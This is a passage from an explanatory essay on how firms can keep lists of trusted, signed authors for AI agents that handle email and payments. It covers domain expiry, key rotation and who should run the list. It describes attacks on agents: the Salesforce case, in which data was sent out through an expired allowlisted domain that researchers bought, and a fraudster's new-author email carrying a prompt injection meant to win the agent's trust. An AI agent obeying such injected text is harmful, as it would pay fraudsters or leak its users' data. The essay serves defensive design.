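Salesforce's list of approved domains should have blocked the last step, but one domain on it "had expired and become available for purchase", as Noma told readers in a passage quoted by the news site Salesforce Ben. The researchers registered it for $5, according to BeyondMachines. Salesforce has since regained control of the domain and stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses, The Hacker News (2025) reported.

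That list contained permitted destinations for data, not permitted authors. But suppose the customer's agent accepts any key that harrowpaper.example publishes. If Harrow Paper closes and stops paying for its domain, a fraudster could buy it and publish a new key for "ruth" without any change to the customer's list.

Software package archives have had this problem with their authors. Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?*, studied 1.63 million packages on npm, the main archive for JavaScript code. They found 2,818 maintainers' email addresses on domains that anyone could buy. A buyer could have used password-reset emails to take over up to 8,494 packages, unless the maintainers had set up a second login check or used a different address for their npm accounts.

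Finding the expired domains took some manual work. An automated search at a domain seller marked 5,346 domains as available, but nearly half of them were not for sale. If a firm's software had suspended suppliers based on that search, it would have cut off many whose domains were fine.

PyPI, the Python archive, now checks every day for expired domains. PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) reports that the archive had withdrawn its verification of more than 1,800 email addresses since early June 2025, about 1,500 in the first batch. It no longer sends password resets to those addresses. Authors didn't have to remember anything, which is a strong argument for letting a platform do this part of the work. But PyPI doesn't detect a domain that changes hands without expiring, because it assumes that both parties agreed to the transfer. If a new owner bought Harrow Paper and its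 domain, Omar's firm would still have to decide whether to trust the new management.

### Replacing keys when algorithms are retired

Keys can also become unsafe through no fault of their owners, when somebody finds a weakness in the mathematics. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which aims to withstand quantum computers. Both companies planned to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

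Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, had supported the US government's call for everyone to make the same move as soon as possible.

The 5 December statement doesn't name the affected algorithms, so the keeper of a trusted-author list can't tell which entries have a problem. The firm with 1,000 authors might decide to replace every key that uses an older algorithm. If that meant replacing every author's key within six months, it would have to check 1,000 new keys, compared with 350 in an ordinary half-year. The checks would take 183 hours at the earlier rate.

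Ruth could save her customers some of this work by signing her new key with the old one. Her signature is good evidence that the new key is hers until somebody learns to break the old algorithm. After that, a forger could sign a false replacement key the same way, and the firm would have to go back to phoning people. It is therefore better to start replacing keys early, and to record the algorithm beside each key so that software can find those that still use the old one.

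People do change algorithms if they have enough time. Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security of SSH Client Signatures*, collected 31.6 million SSH public keys that programmers had published on three code-sharing platforms. They found a clear move from RSA to EdDSA, a newer method, and no weakness in the large majority of the keys. But EdDSA isn't one of the post-quantum standards either, so people who switched to it will have to switch again.

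Even some of these fairly expert users still had unsafe keys. In January 2025, the researchers found 98 keys short enough to break, 139 made with poor random numbers, and 149 with factors that were small or shared with another key. GitLab planned to warn users who uploaded certain weak keys. GitHub closed the researchers' report as out of scope because its policy makes users responsible for what they upload.

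A software bug can have the same effect as a broken algorithm. Bäumer and colleagues found that PuTTY, a popular SSH program, leaked information about one type of private key whenever it signed with one. With 58 signatures, an attacker had at least an even chance of computing the key. PuTTY's developers fixed the program, but signatures made before the fix could still be used in the attack. Anyone who had used such a key needed a new one, and everyone who had listed the old key needed to remove it.

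### Whether agents are different from email

There are several reasons to expect signing to do better with agents than it has with email. The most obvious is that software checks the signature every time, so nobody has to notice an icon. But software also applies any mistakes in the list every time. The banks' servers checked every SSH key and still accepted those of people who had left.

Lists can also be short. A firm might treat nearly all incoming email as information and require signatures only from the ten people who can approve large payments or change bank details. At the rates in the earlier example, that means seven changes a year, which one careful person could handle. This is probably the best argument for trusted-author lists. But the agent then does less on its own. If Ruth isn't one of the ten, somebody else has to approve her invoices, or the firm has to write a rule for paying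 them, such as matching each one to an order.

Higher stakes give the firm a better reason to do the work. Omar loses nothing if he ignores the signature on a newsletter, but an agent that pays a false invoice might lose the firm $20,000. If staff time costs $40 an hour, the 128 hours of checks in the large example would cost about $5,100 a year, so the firm would break even if the checks prevented one such loss every four years. But it should compare this with simpler precautions, such as phoning a supplier only when somebody asks to change the supplier's bank details, which should happen far less often than 700 times a year. The banks in Ylonen's account also had a lot at stake, and they still didn't keep their lists up to date.

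Many firms already run login directories that list employees, their roles and often the day they leave. An agent that takes instructions only from staff could use the same directory, so the firm wouldn't need to maintain a second list. This seems much more promising than asking each employee to keep a list of colleagues' keys.

But the directory may not include everything that sends instructions. Ylonen found that automated processes often used SSH keys, while most systems for managing access dealt only with people. AI agents that instruct other agents could be left out in the same way. Suppliers are usually missing too, unless the firm creates accounts for them.

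Finally, an agent could maintain the list itself. It could remind Ruth that her key expires next month, ask Harrow Paper once a quarter whether she still works there, and suspend entries that nobody has used for a year. It might well do this better than Omar, who could get bored and neglect these routine checks.

Admitting a new author is much riskier. Suppose an email says, "I have taken over from Ruth Marsh. Here is my key." The agent has no earlier key to compare it with. Most of the briefed participants in *Johnny 2* failed to handle this new-identity problem. An attacker could also include a prompt injection in the email to influence the agent's decision about whether to trust him. If he succeeded, all his later instructions would carry a valid signature from a listed author.

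Past decisions can help an agent guess what its owner would want, but they don't solve this problem. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) tested a model that predicted people's choices about sharing data with agents. Its high-confidence predictions were right 94.4% of the time, but its accuracy was 66.9% when it had no record of the person's earlier choices. If Omar reliably approved new contacts at Harrow Paper, the model could learn that pattern. It would then predict that he would approve the fraudster too, because his preferences contain no information about who sent the email.

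A firm could therefore let the agent suspend entries but require a person to admit authors, widen permissions or accept a new key. Even suspensions need some care, because an attacker might trick the agent into suspending Ruth's real key and then write to Omar as Ruth, from a new address, asking for help. Omar would be expecting her to have trouble, so a new key would seem plausible.

### Who could run the list

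Four parties could do the work, and each knows different things:

| List-keeper | What it is well placed to know | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's user | Whom they deal with and what they want done | Departures and stolen keys at other organisations |
| The user's employer | Its own staff and their roles, and which suppliers it pays | Staff changes at its suppliers |
| The platform that provides the agent or email | Expired domains, weak keys and suspicious logins | What each author should be allowed to do |
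| The sending domain | Who works there and which keys they use | What each customer has agreed to accept |

For a household, the platform seems the most realistic choice to maintain the list. It can recognise accounts, retire old algorithms and suspend unused entries without the owner having to remember. The owner would still have to approve each person and set limits, and Yan's results suggest that many owners would choose to have the agent ask. Relying on the platform also gives it a lot of power, because the company could add an author or let a false account through.

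In business, the supplier, the customer and the platform could divide the work. Harrow Paper would publish its employees' keys on its own domain and remove Ruth's when she left. The customer would keep one entry for Harrow Paper, with the domain, a spending limit and the bank account on file. The platform would watch for expired domains and outdated algorithms. In the example with 200 suppliers, the customer's list would shrink from 1,000 authors to 200 companies, and the customer would rarely have to check a new key by hand.

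This arrangement keeps the signer's name, which a single company key would lose, and meets some of the conditions under which digital signing has succeeded elsewhere. But Harrow Paper has to run a directory mainly for its customers' benefit. If its administrator forgets to remove Ruth, her key will keep working, and no customer can tell. The customer's spending limit is then the main protection against her, or against anyone who has her old laptop.

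Somebody at the customer's firm also has to enter the right domain at the start, and not the fraudster's hyphenated one.
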